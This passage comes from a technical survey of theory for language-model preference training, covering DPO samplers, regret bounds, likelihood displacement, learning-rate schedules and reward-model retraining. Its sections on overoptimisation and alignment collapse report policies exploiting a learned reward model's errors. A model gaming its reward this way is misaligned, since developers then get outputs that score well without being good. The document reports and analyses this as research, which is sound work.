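The tested sampler also differs considerably from the proved one. The theorem starts from uniform sampling and multiplies the chance of drawing a pair by $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in implicit reward. The practical version starts from the current policy and draws the two responses from

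$$\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}.$$

Multiplying these together now gives a factor of $e^{\Delta/(2\beta)}$, which matches the theorem's factor only at $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=0.1$, a difference of 1 makes a pair 148 times as likely, compared with 2.7 times in the theorem. Shi and colleagues also combine the two models' scores token by token. This normalises at every token, so it generally gives a different distribution over whole responses.

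The experiments also used different mixture proportions from those given by the paper's formula. The formula makes the tilted part 96% of the pairs on Safe-RLHF and 61% on Iterative-Prompt, but the experiments used 70% and 100%. The Iterative-Prompt run therefore involved no mixing, although the tilted part alone gave no stable advantage in the paper's simulations. The experiments show that the choice of sampler matters, but they provide little evidence for the proved difference between geometric and quadratic convergence.

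### Better responses and fresh responses

A second ranking concerns the quality of the preferred responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which a response is a single number, the policy is a normal distribution, and the reward falls with squared distance from a target. It compares ordinary and best-of-$K$ sampling for one response in each pair.

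If the policy's mean is $\delta$ standard deviations from the target, with $\delta$ large, best-of-$K$ sampling multiplies the curvature of the loss by about $(\delta^2+1)/2$, which is 13 at $\delta=5$. Close to the target, the curvature can fall to three quarters of its ordinary value or less. Better responses should therefore help most when the policy is poor. The paper's result for the gradient is weaker because it compares upper bounds, and a larger upper bound doesn't guarantee a larger gradient.

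They tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter model by replacing the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the best of several samples. The resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. A second policy, trained for a further round on newly sampled responses, won 52.1% against the first and 58.6% against ordinary DPO. This ranking matches the prediction, but the extra round of training may explain part of the second policy's lead. The three win rates also don't fit a single Bradley–Terry model well, since the first two would imply 54.8% for the third, not 58.6%.

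Online training, which uses fresh responses, often beats offline training, which uses a fixed dataset. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a clear advantage for online methods in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Coverage theory offers one reason, but the advantage may not require fresh samples. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained selectively on existing data in a way that imitates how people perceive probabilities. Their offline versions matched online ones and ran up to six times faster. Whether online training does better therefore depends on how the offline method uses its data, and worst-case coverage constants don't account for that.

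### Why greedy methods do better than their regret bounds

Regret is the total shortfall over all $T$ rounds of online training. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* showed that an algorithm that samples from the policy implied by its latest reward estimate has regret of order $\log T$ on the penalised objective. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that such bounds seem pessimistic because they apply to a harder task than many users need. Penalised regret stops growing only when every probability in the policy is right. Kang instead measures "temperature-zero regret", the reward lost by always choosing the response that the learned reward ranks highest.

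Under Kang's assumptions, this regret stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. If the best response leads all others by at least a fixed margin, any reward function that picks the wrong response predicts preferences worse than the true reward by at least a fixed amount. The probability that such a function still fits the data better than the true reward after $t$ rounds falls like $e^{-ct}$, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite. For a fixed dataset, the same reasoning gives an expected regret that falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

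The margin assumption is much stronger than it looks, because it applies to every reward function in the class, not only the true one. Suppose two functions in the class give the highest reward to different responses to the same prompt, and one can change continuously into the other without leaving the class. The top two responses must then tie at some point in between, which breaks the assumption. Neural reward models with continuous weights form such a class, unless every setting of the weights ranks the same response highest for each prompt. A finite list of candidate rewards can satisfy the assumption, but then training has to choose from that list.

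Kang tested the prediction in a simulation with six responses and 25 reward parameters, on a problem selected so that the best response always led by at least 0.27. Total regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. With a fixed dataset, an exponential curve fitted the regret better than a $1/n$ curve ($R^2$ of 0.875 versus 0.656 on a log scale). Kang acknowledges that the fitted class of reward functions violates the margin assumption, because it contains one that rates all six responses equally.

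The theorem correctly predicts the shape of the curve under conditions it doesn't cover, but its constants are too large to be useful for forecasting regret. For pairwise comparisons, $1/c$ contains a factor of $e^{8B/\beta}$, where $B$ bounds the rewards after centring. With $B=1$, $\beta=1$ and a generous value of 1 for the difference in predictive loss, the upper bound on total regret is about 5 million times the largest possible regret in one round. At $\beta=0.1$, it is more than $10^{37}$ times that one-round regret. The simulation had no language model, so it is better evidence for the distinction between the two kinds of regret than for why online DPO succeeds.

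### Do trained models end up where the theory puts them?

The closed-form solution makes a testable prediction about the endpoint. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, write it in terms of the share $\alpha$ of raters who prefer $y_w$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

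From this they calculate how often a perfectly optimised policy would make the preferred response the more probable one. They call this share the ranking accuracy, and compare the ideal value with that of real models on the AlpacaFarm validation data. The ideal depends on $\beta$, so the table gives the median over a range of values:

| Model | Measured | Ideal | Measured, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
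|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 points. Some of the models didn't train on these comparisons, so part of each gap may come from unfamiliar data rather than poor optimization. The ideal values may also be too high. When there are only a few raters, they often all agree by chance, and the formula then makes the preferred response infinitely more likely, whatever the reference policy.

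Even so, Chen, Malladi and colleagues found low ranking accuracy on training data too, and DPO rarely corrected a wrong ranking. The loss can fall a long way without this happening. If the reference log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one are −20 and $\beta=0.1$, an implicit reward lead of 1 for the preferred response lowers the pair's loss from 0.693 to 0.313. But the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the lead is above 2, where the loss is below 0.127. Zephyr could therefore order nearly all its training pairs correctly by implicit reward and still have low ranking accuracy.

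Ranking accuracy is a poor measure of a policy's quality. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that it rises with the win rate while the model is close to the reference policy, but that the two become negatively correlated once the model has moved far away. Tang and colleagues found that offline training produced policies that were better at classifying pairs but worse at generating responses than those trained online. Since the DPO loss measures pairwise classification, a lower loss can't be taken as evidence of a better policy.

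### When more optimization makes the policy worse

The best-known measurements of this problem in RLHF come from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* in 2023. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score roughly followed

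$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with $a$ and $b$ depending on the size of the smaller reward model. The curve peaks at $\log d=a/b-1$ and returns to zero at $\log d=a/b$. If the formula holds that far, a policy loses its entire gain when its KL divergence is $e^2\approx7.4$ times the divergence at the peak.

In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and co-authors found a similar rise and fall in quality for DPO and two related methods, although these have no separate reward model. Quality often began to fall before the end of the first epoch. Zephyr's benchmark scores improved for three epochs, so the timing varies between models and measures of quality.

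A convergence bound can't locate this peak. The bound of Nika and colleagues only falls as training continues, so the longest run always has the best guarantee. True reward can still rise and then fall within that bound, but the theorem doesn't predict it.

Newer experiments don't always test for the problem. Shi and colleagues used an existing reward model to simulate a true Bradley–Terry model and keep the experiments controlled. They used the same model for labels and evaluation, so their policies couldn't exploit a difference between the two. Kim, Bai and colleagues report no sign of reward hacking in their online DPO model's responses, but they stopped after two rounds of improved data.

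### Convex theory and learning-rate schedules

A theory with false assumptions can still make good predictions. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence. It compares a bound for stochastic gradient descent on convex losses with the pretraining of language models, whose losses aren't convex.

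The bound needs neither smoothness nor the PL condition, only convexity and a limit $G$ on the typical size of the noisy gradients. If $D$ is the distance from the starting point to a good solution and $\gamma$ is the base learning rate, the excess loss at the final step is at most

$$\frac{a\,D^2}{\gamma}+b\,\gamma\,G^2,\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad\gamma^*=\frac DG\sqrt{\frac ab}.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend only on the schedule, which sets how the learning rate changes over the run. Nobody knows $D$ or $G$ for a language model, but both cancel in the ratio of one schedule's best learning rate to another's. If each schedule uses its best learning rate, $D$ and $G$ also affect only the height of the predicted loss curve, not its shape. The DPO rate has no such ratio to test, because its unknown constants multiply the rate itself.

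The predicted shape closely matched the validation loss of a 210-million-parameter model. When a schedule keeps the learning rate constant and then lowers it to zero, the loss and the bound both drop suddenly as the reduction begins. At 50,000 steps, the bound is about $3.5\,DG/\sqrt T$ for a constant rate and about $2.7\,DG/\sqrt T$ if the rate is lowered over the last 20% of training. The bound drops suddenly only if the gradient norms don't shrink towards zero, but many theorems about preference optimization prove that the full gradient does vanish. Both can be true because noise, which explains the curve, can keep the gradients of individual batches large even as the full gradient vanishes.

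Schaipp and colleagues also used the theory to make predictions:

- The best base learning rate for a linear decline over the whole run should be about $e^{0.7}\approx2$ times the best rate for a decline over the last 20%. Measurements on a 124-million-parameter model matched this almost perfectly, and the linear schedule reached a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660.
- Someone who extends a run to twice its planned length should multiply the learning rate by 0.525 for the added part. This lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate unchanged, which is equivalent to about 6% more training.

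The match has limits. The theory describes stochastic gradient descent, while the language models were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. After the learning rate was cut in the extended runs, the loss fell more slowly than predicted. A more common type of bound, which applies to the best loss so far instead of the final loss, didn't resemble the measured curves at all. Schaipp and colleagues say they can't explain why convex theory works so well here.

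Later work extends the agreement between proved rates and measured training. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) derives a best peak learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ and an excess loss that shrinks at the same rate, so halving the excess takes four times as many steps. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) fits a $1/\sqrt t$ curve to the last 75% of a training run for a 2-billion-parameter model, and accurately predicts later losses in long runs from early ones. *Universal scaling law* (2026) uses the $1/\sqrt T$ rule to carry a learning rate from small training runs to larger ones.

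All this evidence comes from pretraining and image classification, so it doesn't establish the same agreement for preference training. Pretraining usually sees each example once, so its training and test losses nearly coincide. DPO often repeats a small dataset, and online methods change the data distribution as the policy changes. The two learning-rate ratios would be easy to test on DPO because they require neither $D$ nor $G$. If they held, they would help developers reach a lower DPO loss in fewer steps, but developers would still need to measure response quality to decide when to stop.

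## Which theories of training dynamics predict what is observed?

A bound on the final error does not show which responses gain probability during training. Another group of theories analyzes individual gradient steps instead, and their basic calculation does not assume convexity, a PL condition or coverage.

### One DPO step

Write $s(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the gradient of a response's log probability, with $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the preferred and rejected responses. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on one pair moves the parameters by $\eta\beta\sigma(-z)(s_w-s_l)$. To first order, the log probability of any response $y$, in the data or not, changes by

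$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x)\approx\eta\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\langle s(y),\,s_w-s_l\rangle.$$

For the preferred response the inner product is $\|s_w\|^2-\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$, and for the rejected one it is $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\|s_l\|^2$. The first minus the second is $\|s_w-s_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so a small step never narrows the margin. But the preferred response loses probability whenever $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle>\|s_w\|^2$, which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response has the longer one. For example, if $\|s_w\|=1$, $\|s_l\|=1.5$ and the cosine between them is 0.8, the inner product is −0.2 for the preferred response and −1.05 for the rejected one. Both responses become less likely, but the margin grows because the difference is 0.85. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

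Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, tracked these inner products while training a 500-million-parameter Qwen model. The preferred response's log probability rose slowly and then fell, and its inner product changed from positive to negative, as the formula requires. They also claim that the gap between the two probabilities can't shrink, but this holds only for log probabilities. For example, if the preferred response has a probability of 90%, the rejected one has 1%, and their gradients are parallel with lengths 1 and 1.5, the preferred response loses 60 times as much probability as the rejected one, so the gap shrinks.

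A tabular policy can't show displacement on a single pair, because the preferred response's inner product is $1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)$, which is always positive. Theorems that assume a tabular policy therefore leave out this mechanism.

A fall in the probability of $y_w$ isn't always a mistake, though. Under the intended policy, the implicit reward of $y_w$ is $r^*(x,y_w)-\beta\log Z(x)$, which is negative when much better responses are available. Suppose $y_w$ has reward 1, a response with a reference probability of 10% has reward 2, and all the others have reward 1 or less. At $\beta=0.1$, the intended policy lowers the log probability of $y_w$ by about 7.7 relative to the reference policy. Displacement is harmful when the lost probability goes to worse responses.

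### Where the probability goes

By early 2024, several groups had reported that the preferred response's probability can fall during training, and had attributed this to limited model capacity, long responses or the preceding supervised fine-tuning. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) removed most of these complications by training on a single prompt, which contained a statement to agree or disagree with, and one-token answers. In every setting tried, the preferred token's probability dropped by at least 21 percentage points at some stage of training. When the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but harmless variants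 such as lower-case "yes" gained instead.

Their explanation uses the token vectors in the unembedding matrix. Suppose each token has two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at $(1,1)$, "Never" at $(1,2)$ and "Yes" at $(-1,0)$. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector along their difference, $(0,-1)$. Both tokens have the same negation value, so the model learns only to be less emphatic. The scores change by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 0 for "Yes". If the three tokens start at 70%, 10% and 20%, their log probabilities change at rates of −0.1, −1.1 and +0.9, so "No" becomes less likely even though it is preferred, and "Yes" becomes more likely. Training the token vectors as well raises the probability of "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

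For longer responses, the theory treats every hidden vector as a free parameter, which a real network's hidden vectors are not. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden vectors over the positions of the preferred and the rejected response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

The score has the same form as the displacement condition above, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. The exact expression also has a coefficient for each pair of positions, which the score sets to 1 because most have been found to be positive in practice.

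Computing the score takes one forward pass over the data, so it can be used to make predictions before training starts. For each of several models, Razin, Malladi and colleagues took five subsets of 512 comparisons from UltraFeedback, at different percentiles of the score, and ran DPO on each. Subsets with higher scores always had larger falls in the likelihood of the preferred responses, and in the lowest-scoring subsets that likelihood rose. Neither the edit distance between the responses nor the similarity of their last hidden vectors predicted the result. The score partly measures length. In Llama 3 8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive, so a long rejected response raises the score. This fits the gradient condition, since longer responses tend to have larger gradients.

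The most worrying result came from safety training. The researchers sampled two answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct for each unsafe prompt and marked refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to raise it. Training on only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented this drop and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term to the loss did.

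### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, looked at the negative half of the DPO gradient. Suppose a step of size $a$ pushes down the log probability of token $l$ by changing the softmax scores directly. The gradient of $\log\pi_l$ in the scores is a one-hot vector minus the probability vector, so the score of every other token $i$ rises by $a\pi_i$, and

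$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}\propto\pi_i\,e^{a\pi_i}\qquad(i\ne l).$$

The most likely of the other tokens gets the largest multiplier and always gains. With probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, pushing down the last token with $a=1$ gives 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The top token gains 10.3 points, of which only 0.8 come from the rejected token and the rest from the second and third tokens, which were not rejected.

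In DPO, the positive half of the gradient partly cancels the squeezing effect. At the first token where two responses differ, both have the same context, so the probability vectors cancel and only the two one-hot vectors remain. Squeezing therefore can't explain the results of the one-token experiments with "No" and "Never", which must come from the arrangement of the token vectors. At later tokens the contexts differ, so the cancellation is incomplete. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated with both gradients and long responses. To extend the analysis over many steps, they assume that the relative influence of one example on another stays fairly stable, which is a weaker assumption than the kernel regime.

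One study ran DPO on 5,000 comparisons with Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and tracked many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. All of the tracked responses became less likely, including paraphrases that never appeared in training. To find where the probability went, the study recorded the model's most likely token at each position in every preferred response. The total log probability of these tokens, which don't necessarily form a good or even coherent answer, rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs.

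The fall in the probability of preferred responses was known before the theory, but the theory also suggested a counterintuitive remedy. Ren and Sutherland first trained the model to imitate the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO would no longer push down unlikely text. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The other responses they tracked also lost probability more slowly, as predicted, although the extra supervised data may account for some of the improvement.

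### Correlated data and unequal gradients

Later accounts attribute the drop in preferred responses' probability to the data or to the balance between the two gradients. Kim, Bai and colleagues prove that a step raises a response's probability if its true win rate exceeds the rate the model implies, and leaves the probability unchanged if the response is absent from the data. Their theorem doesn't account for the effect of one response on another. Even in a tabular softmax, a step on one pair changes the log probability of every absent response in proportion to $\pi(y_l)-\pi(y_w)$. In their experiment, a step on a single pair moved both responses' probabilities in the expected directions, but a step on the whole dataset lowered the probability of many preferred responses. They attribute this partly to responses having similar meanings.

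*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", which are rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO doesn't distinguish these from other rejected responses at the start of training, because every pair begins with $z=0$. In the analysis in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, negative gradients make errors grow quickly along sharply curved directions of the softmax scores.

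If the two gradients are out of balance, one can weight them separately. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give the preferred gradient a weight $d_w$ and the rejected one a weight $d_l$. When their cosine $\rho$ is positive, the preferred response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise if

$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac1\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}.$$

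DPO fixes the ratio $d_w/d_l$ at 1. In the example with $\rho=0.8$ and a rejected gradient 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, the permitted range is 1.2 to 1.875, so DPO's ratio is too low. The paper's method, reward calibration, sets the ratio to $\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$, which is 1.5 here and always falls inside the range, so the preferred response becomes more likely.

Calibration often kept the probability of preferred responses from falling in models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters. Its effect on quality was less consistent. With Mistral 7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%, but the uncalibrated run had evidently broken down. That run scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Objectives that trained normally already averaged about 36%, and calibration changed their averages by less than half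 a point. With Qwen2.5 7B, DPO's average rose from 44.8% to 45.3%. The calibrated update is generally not the gradient of the DPO loss, so theorems about DPO's minimum no longer apply to it.

### When the reward barely varies

A different local calculation explains slow progress in RLHF. The gradient of the average reward $J$ is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)\,s(y)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's mean reward. Subtracting $\bar r$ changes nothing because $s(y)$ averages to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

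$$\|\nabla J\|\le\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_\pi(r)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_\pi\|s(y)\|^2}.$$

If the policy's responses all receive nearly the same reward, the gradient is nearly zero, even if that reward is low. The KL penalty has no effect at the start of training.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper bound on the size of a prompt's gradient that is proportional to the standard deviation of its reward, raised to the power 2/3. The same bound holds for PPO at the start of each iteration. Adam doesn't fix the small gradients of prompts whose rewards vary little, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and these prompts still contribute little to it compared with the others.

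They then looked for such prompts in seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts for which the reward was low on average and barely varied, and reinforcement learning hardly improved the answers to them. Raising the learning rate, sampling at a higher temperature and adding an entropy penalty did not solve the problem. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning worked better, because it makes the model produce some better answers for reinforcement learning to build on. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

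*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the training reward across the policy's initial responses. A variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. An accurate reward model can therefore still train a policy slowly. Developers usually measure accuracy as the share of pairs a reward model ranks correctly, which doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give the policy's usual responses scores of 0.50 and 0.49, with large differences only among responses the policy never produces.

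This lower bound holds for general language models trained with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. A second theorem shows that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can train the policy faster than a perfectly accurate one, but it also assumes a tabular policy. Even the faster training can take time inversely proportional to the initial probability of a good response, as in the earlier two-response calculation.

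The test of the theory used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained new reward models on its labels. Some learned from pairs written by the policy, Pythia 2.8B, and others from pairs already in UltraFeedback. The test also included a version of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but compressed the differences between scores. All the rewards were on the same overall scale.

| Reward used for training | Variance under the initial policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
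|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch, the correlation between initial variance and the gain in the training reward was 0.98. The correlation with the gain in ArmoRM's score was 0.83, and it rose to 0.94 when Razin, Wang and colleagues averaged variance with accuracy. These correlations come from a few reward models, including one built to have low variance. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, this advantage faded, and ArmoRM's score could fall as the policy exploited the learned models' errors. Variance therefore predicts the speed of early training, and accuracy matters more later.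 In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not in ArmoRM's, because it was inaccurate.

### The direction that linearised DPO approaches

The one-step theories don't identify an endpoint. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, get part of one by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the start of training. The margin of pair $i$ is then $m_i=\langle\Phi_i,\Delta\theta\rangle$, where $\Phi_i=\beta(s_w-s_l)$ is fixed and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters. Gradient flow on the summed loss gives

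$$\Delta\theta(T)=\sum_iA_i(T)\,\Phi_i,\qquad A_i(T)=\int_0^T\sigma(-m_i)\,dt.$$

Each pair's weight $A_i$ grows while its margin is small. If some parameter change orders every pair correctly, the margins grow without limit, but a classical theorem on logistic regression shows that the direction of $\Delta\theta$ converges to the maximum-margin direction. This is the unit vector $u$ that makes the smallest $\langle u,\Phi_i\rangle$ as large as possible. Only the hardest pairs, called support pairs, determine it.

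Sasaki and Sato also bound the number of support pairs. If there are $k$ support pairs, each with margin $\gamma$ along $u$, the sum of their feature vectors has length at least $k\gamma$ and at most $\sqrt{k\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products $\langle\Phi_i,\Phi_j\rangle$. So $k\le\lambda_{\max}/\gamma^2$. For 100 comparisons, the upper bound is 14 support pairs in GPT-2 Small and 11 in GPT-2 Medium.

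These results follow from the linear approximation and the assumption that some parameter change orders all pairs correctly. The main theorem, which states that DPO's update is sparse in the parameters, also assumes that each $\Phi_i$ is sparse. The reason for assuming sparsity is that two responses to a prompt often share tokens, whose gradients cancel in the difference. Sasaki and Sato say this cancellation may weaken or vanish when the responses have nothing in common, and warn that the linear approximation may not hold throughout DPO training of large models.

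The measurements broadly agree with the prediction that weight concentrates on a minority of pairs. In full fine-tuning on 1,000 comparisons, the top 10% of pairs had about 11% of the total weight after one epoch. After three epochs they had 52% in Llama 3 8B and 44% in Mistral 7B. But any model trained with a logistic loss, linear or not, would show a similar concentration if some pairs remained hard while the others became easy, so this is weak evidence for a maximum-margin direction in particular. Many DPO runs also stop after one epoch, when the weights are still nearly uniform.

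Between 91% and 95% of the entries of a typical $\Phi_i$ were near zero in five models, compared with 4% to 20% for supervised fine-tuning. Two details weaken this result:

- $\Phi_i$ contains a factor of $\beta$ that the supervised gradient lacks, so a fixed cutoff would count more DPO entries as near zero.
- The theorem bounds the share of parameters that change by the number of support pairs times the share of non-zero entries in each. For GPT-2 Small that is $14\times8.7\%$, or 122%, even if near-zero entries count as zero.

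Other researchers had already found that preference training changes few parameters, so this part of the theory explains that finding after the fact. It makes sparse updates plausible but does not prove that they occur in a model of this kind.

### Collapse when the reward model retrains

In iterative RLHF, the reward model retrains on responses from the current policy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, ask what an ordinary policy gradient leaves out. Here the policy is the upper variable and the reward model responds to it, the reverse of the order in PARL. A policy that anticipated the retraining would maximise an effective reward,

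$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)+\big\langle\bar g,\;\mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle.$$

The vector $\mathcal I(x,y)$ describes how the reward model's best parameters shift when $(x,y)$ gets slightly more weight in the model's training data, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the learned reward over the policy's responses. The second term measures how a response affects future rewards by changing the reward model. Ordinary policy gradients omit this term, so the policy keeps exploiting responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on a narrow set of them may not correct the error. The paper calls this alignment collapse.

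To define $\mathcal I$, the proof assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which Gauthier and colleagues concede is false in general for large neural reward models. The effective reward is also no guarantee of good behaviour. The policy still maximises the learned reward, so it could gain by steering the reward model into new errors. Their practical method avoids much of this problem by considering only how training on a response changes that response's own reward. For a reward model trained with squared error, the correction is

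$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\|^2,$$

which penalises overrated responses. It requires the true reward, so a second version estimates the error from the difference between two successive versions of the reward model.

In a simulation with a small neural reward model, ordinary training approached the best action and then drifted away from it, while the corrected version did not. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. A further experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, with another language model supplying the preferences, and compared answers on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Leaving out ties, the version with access to the true preferences won 63.2% of comparisons with ordinary training. However, it used those preferences to choose among candidate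 responses, an advantage that ordinary training didn't have. In a fairer comparison, the version without that access won 54.6%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. This experiment trained only the last part of the reward model, so it was closer to the convex assumption than full reward-model training would be.

### What the local theories give up

These theories make claims about part of a training run rather than guarantees about the whole run, and most make at least one prediction that an experiment could have contradicted.

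| Theory | Main assumption | Already observed | Tested prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-vector similarity (Razin, Malladi and colleagues) | Hidden vectors are free parameters | Preferred responses lose probability | The CHES score ranks datasets by the size of the fall |
| Squeezing (Ren and Sutherland) | Influence between examples stays fairly stable | The same | Imitating rejected responses first improves DPO |
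| Separate weights (Chen, Wu and colleagues) | Small steps on one pair | The same | Rebalancing the gradients protects preferred responses |
| Reward variance (Razin, Wang and colleagues) | Exact gradients and small steps | More accurate reward models don't always train better policies | Variance predicts early progress |
| Maximum margin (Sasaki and Sato) | Linear approximation, separable pairs | Few parameters change | Weight concentrates on a few pairs |
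| Steering the reward model (Gauthier and colleagues) | Strongly convex reward loss | Policies exploit reward models | Correcting for retraining improves answers |

A theory that predicts neither a convergence rate nor an endpoint can be used to study the networks that developers train. The inner-product formula holds for any differentiable model if the step is small enough, and every term in it can be measured. With Adam, the actual parameter update replaces $s_w-s_l$. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the approach to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Its influence score, derived from a simplified model, identifies harmful tokens before the update.

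Adding up the formula over a training run requires knowing how the gradients change. In the experiment by Jian and colleagues, the preferred response gained probability at first and lost it later, so the direction of change at the first step would have wrongly predicted the end of the run. A forecast for a whole dataset also requires the inner products between a response and every training pair, because updates from other prompts can outweigh the update from the response's own prompt.
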